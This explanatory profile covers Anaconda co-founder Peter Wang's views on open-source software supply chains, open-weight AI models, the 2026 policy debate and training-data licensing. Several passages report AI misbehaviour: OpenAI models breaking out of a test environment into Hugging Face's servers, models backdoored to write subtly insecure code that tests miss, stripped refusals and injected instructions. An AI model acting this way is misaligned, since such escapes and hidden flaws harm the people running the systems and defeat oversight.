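# Peter Wang on open-source AI, AI risk and collective sensemaking

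## Peter Wang, Anaconda and trusted open-source software

Peter Wang is a software developer who co-founded Anaconda and is its Chief AI and Innovation Officer. The company, based in Austin, Texas, distributes software for data analysis and artificial intelligence in the Python programming language. In interviews and talks, Wang has argued that people and companies should be able to run and own the AI models they rely on, that the loss of human autonomy is a greater risk from AI than a violent takeover, and that society has lost much of its ability to reason together.

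Anaconda deals mostly in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share under a public licence. Most of it costs nothing. Anaconda earns its money by making this software safe for companies that want to use it but worry about what it might contain. So when Wang argues for openness, he is also arguing for conditions that benefit his company. That is a reason to understand the business before weighing his arguments, though it doesn't make him wrong.

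### From physics to Python

Wang wanted to study computer science. His father, a physicist, told him that programmers only build tools while scientists use them to make an impact, so Wang took a physics degree at Cornell instead, as he told the investor Martin Casado in *Reining in Complexity* (2020). He graduated in 1999, noticed that friends who programmed worse than he did were getting signing bonuses, and joined a computer graphics start-up, where he began using Python. Around 2004 he moved to Enthought, where he consulted for scientists, according to the Talk Python podcast interview *Catching up with the Anaconda distribution* (2019).

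Wang got the idea for the company from his consulting work. Investment banks and hedge funds could afford any software on the market, but he saw them choosing free, still unpolished Python tools that scientists had written for their own use. He and Travis Oliphant, who had created NumPy, bet that the rest of business would follow. NumPy lets Python do arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and most other Python data tools are built on it. The bet looked odd at the time because big-data systems ran on Java, and people at an early industry conference asked Wang why he was talking about Python at all.

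The founders named the company Continuum Analytics and its main product Anaconda. Customers barely knew the company's name but loved the product's, so the company eventually adopted it. It had delayed the change for fear of alarming the volunteers who write open-source code. Sources disagree about when the company began. SaaS Club's *From 40M Free Users to 8-Figure ARR with Freemium SaaS*, another interview with Wang, gives both 2011 and 2012. The later date has better support, because Wang dates the company's early push to 2012 in both Talk Python and What's Up with Tech?'s *Open Source AI Governance*, from summer 2025.

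The founders set up a nonprofit, NumFOCUS, alongside the company, which is unusual for a start-up. NumFOCUS houses open-source projects and raises grants for them. Wang also created the PyData conferences, for people who analyse data and would feel out of place among professional programmers. The company underwrote the early conferences and handed the series to NumFOCUS once it paid for itself.

Wang was chief technology officer in 2019 and chief executive by 2020. On 30 January 2024, Anaconda (2024) named Barry Libert chief executive. Wang received his present title, kept his seat on the company's board and took charge of a new AI Incubator, an internal research group that works on Python's performance in AI. In October 2025, Anaconda (2025) appointed David DeSanto, previously chief product officer at the software company GitLab, as chief executive.

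Outside the company, Wang sits on the board of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit co-founded by Tristan Harris that campaigns on technology's effects on people. The center's *Team and Board* page gives his job as "Founder & Chief AI Officer". Anaconda's own biography, *Peter Wang*, gives the longer title and "Co-founder", and is the better authority. He was also an early backer of the social network Bluesky, according to an event listing, Luma's *AI Leader + Dev Social*.

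### Computing for people who are not programmers

The founders bet that Python would suit engineers, traders and marketing analysts who had questions too hard for a spreadsheet but didn't want to train as programmers. Wang told SaaS Club that Python would "fit in their heads". It didn't have to be the best tool. Oil and gas companies, for example, already had expensive programs, refined over decades, with polished displays for viewing measurements from inside a well, while the open-source equivalent was whatever somebody had put together in a couple of months. People adopted the open-source tools anyway, and as more of them did, they added what was missing.

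Wang's favourite proof is Python in Excel, which puts these tools in the formula bar of Microsoft's spreadsheet. Anaconda lists it among its investments, along with PyScript, which runs Python inside a web page. Python in Excel shows that Microsoft thought ordinary office workers might want these tools, but not whether many of them use it. It also reaches them through a proprietary program, which is slightly at odds with Wang's enthusiasm for software that its users control.

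Wang wants such people to have data literacy as well as tools, so that they can judge what conclusions a set of figures supports. In the conversation with Casado, Wang argues for this using the example of a photograph, which is shaped by choices even though it looks like raw data. The camera's sensor records colour through a grid of filters, software adjusts the brightness, and a person or the camera sets the exposure time. Every dataset has choices like these built in, so Wang calls data "just frozen models". The slogan is too strong if it means that measurements don't limit what one may conclude, but it is sound as advice, because anyone who treats a table of figures as given will miss the decisions that shaped it.

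Wang had seen what happens otherwise at a large investment bank, which had a million-dollar database that was too slow for the analysis its staff needed. They ran a single query to copy the entire table into a plain file on a shared drive, then did all their real work with scripts on the copy. The bank's data management looked excellent on paper, but the figures that mattered came from that file.

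### How bad code gets in

People who are not programmers also have trouble judging the code they install, and they install a lot of it. A package is a bundle of code that does a particular job, such as drawing charts, along with a list of the other packages it needs, which have lists of their own. When a user asks for one package, the installer fetches everything on these lists, so a single command may bring in dozens of packages the user has never heard of. A program's software supply chain is all the outside code it depends on and the route by which that code arrives.

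Anaconda began with a more basic problem in that chain, getting packages to work together. Many scientific packages contain code in languages other than Python, which somebody must compile (translate into instructions for a particular type of machine) with compatible settings. Wang compares a programmer who does this alone to somebody moulding homemade Lego bricks that fit each other but not anyone else's. When the founders approached Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, about a common standard, he suggested that their needs might be unusual enough to require their own system, and they built one. The Anaconda distribution is a couple of hundred packages that the company has compiled to work together, with an installer, conda, that can fetch thousands more.

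A package that fits can still be unsafe, as the attack on LiteLLM showed. LiteLLM connects programs to AI models, and users install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public repository for Python. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner on which the project depended. Attackers who had compromised Trivy obtained a token, in effect a password that one program uses with another, which let them publish under LiteLLM's name. They uploaded two new versions containing hidden code that collected passwords and keys and sent them to a remote server. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* dates the upload to 24 March 2026.

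The first user report reached PyPI after an hour and 19 minutes. PyPI quarantined the package two hours and 32 minutes after the upload, and by then users had downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared that figure with the normal rate of installation and estimated that 40 to 50% of all installs took whatever version was newest, which is not unusual. Attackers can also use stolen keys to compromise other projects in the same way, so one attack of this kind can lead to another.

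Most malware on PyPI is cruder and arrives as a new package, often with a name one typo away from a popular one. The attack on xz, a compression tool, was at the other extreme. It came to light in 2024, and Wang describes it as the work of a state-level attacker who acted like a sleeper agent for years and exploited the trust between volunteers. Many other dangerous packages start with an honest mistake rather than an attacker. Someone later finds the flaw and publishes it in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws.

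### What the first customer wanted

Around 2015 a law enforcement agency wrote to the company. Its staff loved the free tools, but it could not let them install random packages from the internet. It asked whether it could buy a repository to run behind its own firewall, where it could ban some packages and force security updates. Wang and Oliphant had no such product, so they built one and sold it to the agency.

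Other customers asked for more, and their requests roughly cover what a curated repository does. It scores packages by their known CVEs and sends alerts. It can filter by licence, because some companies want to keep out code under the GPL, which can require those who distribute software built on such code to publish their own source. It can offer experimental packages to developers and a narrower set to the machines that serve customers. SiliconANGLE's *Anaconda releases data science platform optimized for open-source development* (2025) reported that Anaconda also verifies where packages come from and whether they run on the customer's hardware. Since May 2026, Anaconda has also offered business customers an automatic inventory (Anaconda, 2026). When a new CVE appears, an administrator can search for its number to see which of the organisation's Python set-ups contain the faulty package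 and who owns them.

A company could get quite a bit of this for free. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than about three days old. That alone would have stopped the LiteLLM attack. PyPI also recommends lock files, which record a digital fingerprint of each approved package so that nothing else can take its place. But a cooldown also delays urgent fixes unless somebody makes exceptions, and both measures work only where people switch them on. A company that pays Anaconda gets rules that apply to all its staff, and somebody else does the checking.

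It still has to trust that somebody. A scan for known flaws cannot find a flaw that nobody knows about yet, and a patient attack like the one on xz exploits that gap. Anaconda's evidence for its effectiveness here is weak. Anaconda (2025) advertised a 60% reduction in the risk of security breaches, based on a study it commissioned from Forrester Consulting. The figure describes a "composite organization" that Forrester assembled from customer interviews, and does not come from counting breaches with and without the product.

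### Who pays

Most people who use Anaconda don't pay for it. Wang told SaaS Club that the software had more than 40 million users, which the company estimates from traffic to its servers because users don't have to give an email address. Hundreds of thousands of enterprises used it and a few thousand paid. The buyers are IT managers and compliance officers, who pay for control over what the users do. Annual revenue was in eight figures. Perhaps 30% or more came from the successor to that first private repository, and another good part came from subscriptions to a secure commercial repository hosted by Anaconda.

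This arrangement has caused friction on both sides. New sales staff saw "a box of other people's parts" and could not work out what they were meant to sell. Some employees resented the corporate business as a distraction from the open-source community, while others thought the money spent on the community was wasted. Wang complained in 2019 that some people in the community distrusted Anaconda simply for being a company, though it had published its build tools and recipes from the start. He argues that the two interests coincide because the more people use open-source Python, the more companies need help managing it.

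### From packages to models

AI models are a new kind of software component. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Users can download the weights of an open-weight model, though usually not its training data, while they can use a closed model only through its owner's service. A company that downloads an open-weight model has much the same supply-chain problem as it has with software packages, except that reviewers can't read billions of weights the way they read code, so they have to test how the model behaves.

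Each model also has many versions to keep track of. People retrain open-weight models for special purposes, or quantize them, storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines. Wang says attackers are already probing these models, for instance with inputs that lead a model to ignore its instructions. He told What's Up with Tech? that companies have tended to treat supply-chain security as nice to have in ordinary software, but that they cannot do so with AI.

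The Anaconda AI Platform, launched in May 2025, extended the company's checks to open models. It combined the vetted packages with audit records and, Wang told SiliconANGLE, showed companies which open models they were using and whether those models were secure and properly quantized. In November, Anaconda (2025) added AI Catalyst, a catalogue of vetted models that customers can run in their own cloud accounts or download to a local machine.

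Anaconda made its next additions through acquisitions, with DeSanto rather than Wang speaking for the company. In July, Anaconda (2026) announced that it had bought Kilo Code, an open-source tool in which AI agents write and change software. More than three million developers had used it. Kilo works with over 500 open-weight and commercial models, and companies can host it themselves. The obvious attraction is an agent that builds only with packages and models a company has approved, but Anaconda described this in the announcement as a plan, not yet a feature. In August, Anaconda (2026) bought Enkrypt AI, which tests models and agents for weaknesses. Enkrypt had scanned 25,000 MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, and reported vulnerabilities in 73% of them. Because Enkrypt also sells a remedy for these vulnerabilities, the figure is best read as a sign that the problem is common,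 not as an exact rate.

These purchases have changed Anaconda's stake in the debate over openness. Kilo sends work to both open and closed models, and Enkrypt sells compliance controls for companies that use ChatGPT, so Anaconda can now make money whichever kind of model a customer picks. It would lose most in a market where a few AI companies supplied the model, the tools and the security checks together, leaving customers little to choose or inspect. That gives Anaconda a commercial reason to take sides on AI policy, as it did in 2026, and gives Wang's case for open models support among paying customers.

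## The case for open models and how the law should treat them

In January 2025, eighteen months before Anaconda took up the subject in Washington, Wang made his own case for open models on The Jim Rutt Show, in the episode *Peter Wang on AI, Copyright, and the Future of Intelligence*. Rutt began with the reason many companies would give for using them, that they are wary of sending their data to OpenAI. Wang thought this concern was largely moot because a company can buy a private copy of the model behind ChatGPT from Microsoft and run it in its own part of Microsoft's cloud, where nobody else will see the data. For privacy, he said, this is no different from running an open-weight model such as Llama, Qwen or Mistral.

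His argument after this concession is narrower but harder to answer. A company that uses AI for serious decisions must be able to show, years later, what its model did and why. It can't do that if somebody else keeps changing the model.

### A lender, five years later

Wang gives the example of a lender that uses a language model to read loan applications, some of them handwritten. Without anyone intending it, the model might start to favour certain handwriting, or to treat African-American English differently from what Wang calls "Harvard English". Five years later, a regulator asks whether the lender discriminated.

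To answer, the lender needs the model as it was on the day of the decision, including its weights and its system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. Wang doesn't spell out the test, but the obvious one is to run the old applications again and change one thing at a time, such as the grammar, while keeping the income and debts the same. If the decisions change, the model was biased. Wang expects the lender to have better tools for examining a model by then than anyone had when it refused the loan, and he accepts that the answer may go against the lender.

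A lender that used a hosted model may be unable to test the version it used, because providers update their models and adjust the system prompts. Rutt said this happens every day, and Wang took the changes as a sign that such services were not ready for serious applications. The private copy in Microsoft's cloud doesn't fully solve the problem, because Microsoft still holds the weights and decides how long to keep the model running.

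Providers could meet much of this objection by selling access to a fixed version under a contract to keep it for as long as the law requires the lender to keep its records. So open weights are the surest way to get a reproducible model, but not the only conceivable one. Besides the weights, the lender must save its prompts, the surrounding code and the settings that control how random the model's answers are, or the second run may not match the first. Even a faithful rerun doesn't explain the decision it reproduces. The lender might establish that its model penalised a dialect and still not know how the model weighed a particular applicant. To find that out, it would need the better tools that Wang is betting somebody will build.

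Some professionals already choose models along these lines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that it often prefers closed models for general analysis and drafting. It sees a need for open weights when data cannot leave the premises, research must be reproducible, or a regulator or court will want an audit trail.

### How small a model will do

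Running one's own model is much more practical if the model is small. Wang told Rutt that small models were proving "pretty much good enough" for many purposes. Rutt had just tried one, a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). On three programming projects, he found it as good as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. But when he asked it who Jim Rutt was, it made up plausible books, speeches and companies. He estimated that GPT-4o got about 99% of such answers right.

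Wang's remedy is for each company to build evaluation tests around its own work and run them before relying on a model. He thinks companies need to do this for hosted frontier models too. He would also let small models check their answers with a calculator, a web search or a Python program, and would combine several of them into a system he calls "10 raccoons in a trench coat". Frontier models would mostly produce training data and tests for the small ones.

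Three projects by one programmer are slim evidence, and both of the models Rutt compared are long out of date. Still, there is good reason to expect the claim to hold for narrow jobs, because a company can test a model on them thoroughly. A lender can test a model on thousands of old applications, whereas nobody can write a test that covers every question a customer might ask. But if small models get good by learning from frontier models, a company that owns its small model may still depend on a closed laboratory for the data to train the next one. Training a model on another model's outputs, called distillation, had become one of the main subjects of dispute in Washington by 2026.

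### The letter to Washington

By the summer of 2026, supporters of open models feared that the government would restrict these models. The Interconnects op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* warned in June that new AI rules could ban them, intentionally or not. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies published an open letter against restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X.

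*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published on Microsoft's site, argues that open weights let an organisation choose a model to suit each job instead of paying frontier prices for everything. The signatories also expect open weights to increase competition and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

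The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* emphasised that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but still not Anthropic. Anaconda also signed, but Wang's name does not appear because the signatories are organisations.

Anaconda also published two posts in support of the letter. They give the company's position rather than Wang's own words, though they overlap with what he told Rutt. In the first, Anaconda argues that a company building on a closed model hands the value of its data to the laboratory with every request, and that only open-weight models let the company keep it. This claim is stronger than Wang's and less convincing, since he had already pointed out that a private copy of a closed model keeps the data private. The better argument is that a company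 that pays to adapt a closed model to its work can't take the adapted version elsewhere, because it normally stays on the provider's servers.

Banks, hospitals and federal agencies want to know what is in a model's training data and whether they can audit its reasoning. Anaconda argues that both are harder to find out with closed models. In the second post, it claims that open weights let customers verify a model before they trust it. But downloading the weights doesn't reveal the training data. Wang complained in a 2025 interview that people use the phrase "open-source AI" too loosely, and said that a model isn't truly open unless outsiders can inspect its data and repeat its training. Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which Anaconda names as open-weight models its customers use, fall short of that standard. Customers can still test these models in private for as long as they like, knowing that the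 models won't change in the meantime.

Anaconda also argues that closed models favour the few laboratories that build them first. It doesn't ask customers to give up closed models, and expects most of them to use both kinds. It concedes that "openness by itself does not make you secure", because a company still has to test and govern whatever it downloads. Anaconda sells tools for that work, but the LiteLLM attack is reason enough to believe the claim.

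### What Wang wants from the law

There is little public record of Wang's views on AI regulation. He doesn't appear to have taken a position on whether governments should license AI developers, which would require companies to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model, and he hasn't developed an argument about regulatory capture in AI. The closest he has come to a legal programme is a talk at Harvard in April 2025 with Chandler Vaughn, whom the announcement describes as his company co-founder. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *New Legal Directions for a Global AI Commons* (2025), the talk was about intellectual property and how to build an open commons for AI while respecting human creators. This relates to AMPL, his proposed licences for training data, rather than to rules for developers.

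Wang told Rutt that a whole model fits on a flash drive, so people can train it in a country that allows this and carry its weights anywhere. He was talking about copyright, but a national licensing scheme would face the same difficulty. It could control what American companies release but do little about weights from abroad.

The other is the lender example, which takes strict regulation for granted. Lenders would have little reason to keep a five-year-old model if nobody could hold them accountable for its decisions. Wang's best argument for open models therefore does not support deregulation in general. It fits best with rules that hold the user of a model responsible for the results.

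Wang has not made the argument about regulatory capture, but others have. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, use the term for cases where industry co-opts regulation to put private interests ahead of the public's. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that a ban on open models would do this by giving a few American firms legal protection from competition. He would have the laboratories police their own services instead. When a rival uses thousands of fake accounts to copy a model, the laboratory can see the accounts, the payments and the pattern of questions long before any regulator could. This is a sensible response to illicit distillation, but it doesn't help with weights that are already public, because people can run those models at home without an account that a laboratory could close.

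Suspicion of industry influence should also apply to the letter. Many of its signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models, so they too have a commercial interest in the rules.

Wang's broadest political idea comes from an August 2026 interview, Plutopia News Network's *Peter Wang: Beyond Skynet*. According to the host's summary, he calls for a "constitutional approach to intelligence" that would limit concentrations of technological power, protect people from becoming "informational serfs" and support local and open AI systems. Serfs depended on a lord for their land and couldn't simply leave. The comparison suggests that people who rely on one company's AI to find information and make decisions could end up in a similar position. A constitution limits whoever holds power, including people with good intentions, so on this view it isn't enough for an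 AI company to behave well.

The idea doesn't yet include institutions to enforce the limits or a rule for deciding when power is too concentrated. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), an article by other writers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes a more specific proposal. It calls for a federated system run by local stewards that lets people leave with their data and shows the sources for its answers. It would also put dangerous capabilities in restricted tiers. Wang would have to decide whether to accept this restriction, because it would keep some models from the public.

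### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic, the largest company that did not sign the letter, makes the most careful case for caution. In a company post in late July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers usually train a model to refuse such requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it complies. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model, but none of these measures works on a copy of an open model that someone else already has.

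The letter's signatories accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need capable models too, and that flaws are found faster when many people can look for them, as with open-source software. The comparison with software is only partly right. When someone finds a flaw in a software package, the maintainers publish a fix and users want to install it, but an attacker who has found that a model will help design malware doesn't want a version that refuses.

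Amodei also doubts that wide access always favours defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, where an incident in July 2026 offers evidence for both sides. During an internal test in which OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals, the models broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Mishcon de Reya point out that OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem, and that the defenders at Hugging Face had to work with commercial models that limited the skills they needed. Closed weights prevented neither the break-in nor the delay in noticing it, but OpenAI could stop running the models once it knew. It could not have stopped them if thousands of people had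 held copies.

Much depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and concludes that open models pose a limited risk of an AI takeover. That gap helps if defenders can use the time to find and fix weaknesses in software, but it would help much less with Amodei's virus.

Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous before they release it, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training. That should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the model lacks the dangerous knowledge in the first place. It would probably work less well for hacking, much of which is ordinary programming skill that developers want to keep. In his post for Anthropic, Amodei mentions promising research by the company and AE Studio on new ways of training safer open models, but he wants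 tests to show whether the risk can be reduced.

To address this danger, Amodei mainly proposes mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would exempt weaker ones. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to it. Testers would also have to consider what an open model can do after someone removes its safeguards. Mishcon de Reya think the exemption is the right answer to the charge of regulatory capture, but they don't think AI laboratories should set the threshold alone.

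### Models from China

The debate in Washington over open models is increasingly about their country of origin. In September 2026, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In a joint report published on 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies use Chinese models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States has no open alternative that matches them on price and performance.

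Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, the sort of narrow jobs Wang recommends for small models. DoorDash had also signed the letter. The small model that impressed Rutt was Alibaba's Qwen, which is also Chinese.

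The chairmen compare these models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was affordable and later had to remove at great expense. The comparison is incomplete, because a company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines with no connection to China, and the developer can't switch it off. Replacing a model is also easier than replacing equipment on thousands of masts, at least for a company that has built its systems to allow it. Companies could still become dependent if they rely on a steady supply of cheap new versions and the supplier starts to charge. The chairmen believe that China's "monetization phase" has already begun, while Stout finds it hard to see how a laboratory that gives its models away could recover the cost.

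Their warning about testing is more troubling for Wang. They argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If a developer had trained a model to write subtly insecure code in rare circumstances, a company could test it on its usual work for months and see nothing wrong. Wang's answer to most doubts about small models is evaluation, which is weakest against deliberately hidden flaws. Any model whose training outsiders can't inspect carries the same risk, including American ones, so the chairmen's recommendation that organisations find out which models they are running is useful wherever the models come from.

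### What evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can measure how much an open model helps an attacker compared with a defender, and the answer may well differ between software and biology. They can also track the gap between open and closed models, and plant hidden flaws in a model to see whether ordinary tests find them. Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly on such factual questions, and Amodei wants to settle them by testing.

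Better measurements won't settle who should hold power over AI. Suppose tests showed that releasing a certain model would slightly raise the risk of a serious attack but also free thousands of companies from depending on a few laboratories. Two people could accept both findings and still disagree about releasing it. Someone also has to choose the threshold for testing and decide who may waive it. Amodei most fears that authoritarian governments will gain the most powerful AI, while Wang bases his constitutional approach on a fear of concentrated power in general. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez object that the debate pushes people towards one of two bad outcomes: power in the hands of a few laboratories, or powerful open models without proper oversight. They want to take safety seriously while leaving room for decentralised innovation. That seems the right aim, but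 somebody must still decide what to do when the two conflict.

Open models and mandatory testing needn't conflict for most of the businesses Wang has in mind. The small model that reads a lender's applications would probably fall well below any sensible threshold for mandatory testing. Wang's reproducibility argument also doesn't require anyone to publish the weights of a frontier model, since the lender only needs a copy that it can keep. To justify releasing the most powerful models to everyone, Wang would have to rely on his constitutional argument about power, which he has developed much less.

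## Rights over training data and AI's effect on programmers

Wang has a separate proposal for people whose writing, pictures and code were used to train AI models, because open weights help the models' users but not them. He had decided that copyright could not settle how AI uses people's work, and had been working on the proposal for about a year and a half when he appeared on The Jim Rutt Show.

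### Wine without bottles

For a limited time, copyright lets an author stop other people from copying a work. American law makes exceptions, called fair use, for purposes such as quotation and parody. Copyright protects only the expression, meaning the particular words or brushstrokes, so anyone may use the ideas in a book or paint in another painter's style.

Wang asks how training an image model on an artist's pictures, then prompting it to produce something very like them, differs from compressing the pictures into a password-protected archive and calling the password a prompt. The archive would plainly infringe copyright. But he thinks the comparison fails for most of what a model does, because a model can produce new pictures in a style it learned from the artist, while an archive can only return the files that went in.

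Wang explains this with John Perry Barlow's essay "Selling Wine Without Bottles", which compares an idea to wine and its expression to the bottle. People could once sell ideas only in forms such as books and recordings, so a law that protected the expression also protected the idea. Wang says a language model can give people the idea without the original expression.

Lawmakers left this gap on purpose, since artists have always learned from one another. Wang in effect argues that the gap was tolerable when imitation took years of practice, but may not be now that a model can do it in seconds for anyone who asks.

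He also gives a short history of copyright to show that governments invented it and can change it. Some of his dates are wrong, though the errors don't damage his argument. He puts the Statute of Anne, the first law to give authors copyright, about 150 years before the US Constitution. Parliament passed it in 1710, 77 years before the framers met. He dates Barlow's essay to around 2000, but *Wired* published a version in 1994. He also says that software copyright began in 1976, but the US Copyright Office began registering programs in 1964, and Congress named them in the statute in 1980.

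### When a model does keep a copy

Models can retain much of the exact text of some books, as an archive would. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested for this in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025) by giving models short passages and calculating how likely each model was to continue with the book's exact words. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce passages of a few dozen words at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13%.

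In November 2025, two European courts reached different first-instance decisions on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. The High Court in London ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this counted as reproducing them.

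American judges have focused on whether the copying was fair use. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by Kadrey and other authors, largely because they offered too little evidence of harm. But Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

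With this theory, Chhabria applied fair use to the harm that Wang thinks it can't address, since the competing works needn't copy a single sentence. Alsup rejected the theory, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. Wang was right that the law was unsettled, but too quick to conclude that copyright could not deal with the problem.

### How AMPL would work

Wang's answer is the Anaconda ML Public License (AMPL). He bases it on moral rights, which belong to a work's creator regardless of who owns the copyright. In France, for example, a songwriter who has sold a song can still object to a political party's use of it.

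The creator first chooses from a family of standard terms and attaches them to the work. One option might allow free training as long as educators and researchers can use the resulting model without charge. Another might require payment once a commercial product passes some threshold. The terms can also require anyone who trains on the work to give the model's users certain freedoms, which Wang hasn't specified.

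Suppose a physics teacher publishes an essay on why satellites stay up, and sets the threshold at $10 million in annual revenue. A university that trains a free tutoring model on the essay owes nothing, and neither does a start-up that uses the essay for a paid homework app until its revenue reaches $10 million. Both must pass on whatever freedoms the teacher chose, perhaps the right to download the weights. The price is harder to settle. If the start-up had trained on ten million works and split $1 million equally among them, the teacher would get ten cents.

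Wang wanted to start with Bluesky, whose users had recently shown that they cared about this. Somebody had posted a dataset of a million public Bluesky posts on Hugging Face and taken it down after furious complaints. Wang distinguished between whether people could legally collect the posts and what the users who wrote them wanted. He suggested a profile setting where users could state how others should treat their posts.

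### What became of it

Wang planned workshops for early 2025 to produce a first draft, but Anaconda doesn't appear to have published a finished licence. Mertz's undated slides, *Attribution and Moral Rights in Generative AI*, list AMPL after a framework for describing attribution, which had a page in an Anaconda account on GitHub. There is little record of the project after the Harvard talk in April 2025. An undated Meetup event notice, *Building the Innovation Commons for AI*, advertised an update from Wang on the project, including feedback from sceptics.

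A draft licence called AMPL does exist, but it may not be Wang's. AI Commons' *AMPL* presents version 0.9 of an "AI Model Public License", which has a permissive base and four optional modules. Two modules are very close to Wang's terms. One requires a model trained on the work to carry the same licence, and the other requires commercial users above a revenue threshold to pay into a shared pool. AI Commons' *Events* also lists an event at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in April 2025, the same month and place as Wang's talk. But the organisation traces the licence to its own 2018 research, and AI Commons' *People* doesn't list Wang. The resemblance suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. AI Commons treats the text as a demonstration and isn't yet asking anyone to adopt it.

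Bluesky proposed a simpler system in March 2025. Its "user intents" would let people allow or refuse particular uses of their posts, including AI training, but would not force developers to comply. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the most widely used licences for sharing creative work, recommended the proposal as an example of a preference signal in *CC SXSW Protecting the Commons in the Age of AI* (2025). Its own signals are closer to AMPL because they also cover what AI developers should give back. They were still in development when the organisation offered a workshop at Wikimania 2026, a Wikimedia conference.

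### Who would have to comply

Wang points out that people mostly get software under a licence, and he hopes training data could work the same way. But a software licence is hard to ignore because copying the program without one would infringe copyright. If training is fair use, a developer doesn't need permission and can disregard a data licence's terms. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* concedes that in many cases the conditions of its existing licences don't apply to AI training.

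A contract binds only those who agree to it. Rutt's example was The Well, an online community he had belonged to for 35 years, where members may not quote one another without permission. The Well can expel members who break the rule, but it can't expel a company that collects public web pages without ever joining. Wang objected instead to the rule's name, "You Own Your Own Words". He doubts that anyone can own words the way they own a thing, since an author who shares an idea still has all of it. He wants authors to have a say over AI's use of their work without that kind of ownership, which makes AMPL even more dependent on developers' goodwill.

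Rutt concluded that only a statute would work, though he feared that the intellectual property lobby would shape it. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* also calls for legislation to make creators' choices binding. Wang may have come to agree. According to notes that @reiver posted from a discussion of user intents, Wang wanted regulators to enforce them, but @reiver was only one listener and disliked the idea. @reiver also took Wang's talk of licensing to mean government permission, but given AMPL, Wang could equally have meant licences that authors grant.

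The European Union already has a law of roughly this kind. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. A signal like AMPL could serve as that opt-out, but without such a law, companies would not have to honor it.

Authors would still struggle to show that a model had used their work, or how much their work had contributed to it. At a workshop described by Authors Alliance (2026), participants repeatedly doubted that anyone should try to force attribution at the training stage. AI Commons' *What must be built* calls for enforcement that doesn't depend entirely on litigation. Such enforcement seems necessary because nobody will sue over a ten-cent payment.

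National law is also limited because a model can be trained in one country and used in another, a problem Wang illustrated with his example of a model on a flash drive. Getty dropped its training claim from the London case because it couldn't show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. A government can apply its rules to every model sold in its market, wherever it was trained, but people can share open-weight models without selling them.

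AMPL also does not help with data that companies have already taken. Wang says that developers who trained on work without explicit terms are gambling on how the courts will rule. Rutt raised a more worrying possibility, that established companies would keep the data they have while newcomers had to negotiate for it. AMPL could then entrench the large laboratories whose power Wang wants to limit. Their need for new material might reduce this advantage. Chandrasekhar, in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, warns that AI training may exhaust the indexed web by 2028, which would give people who produce new work more bargaining power.

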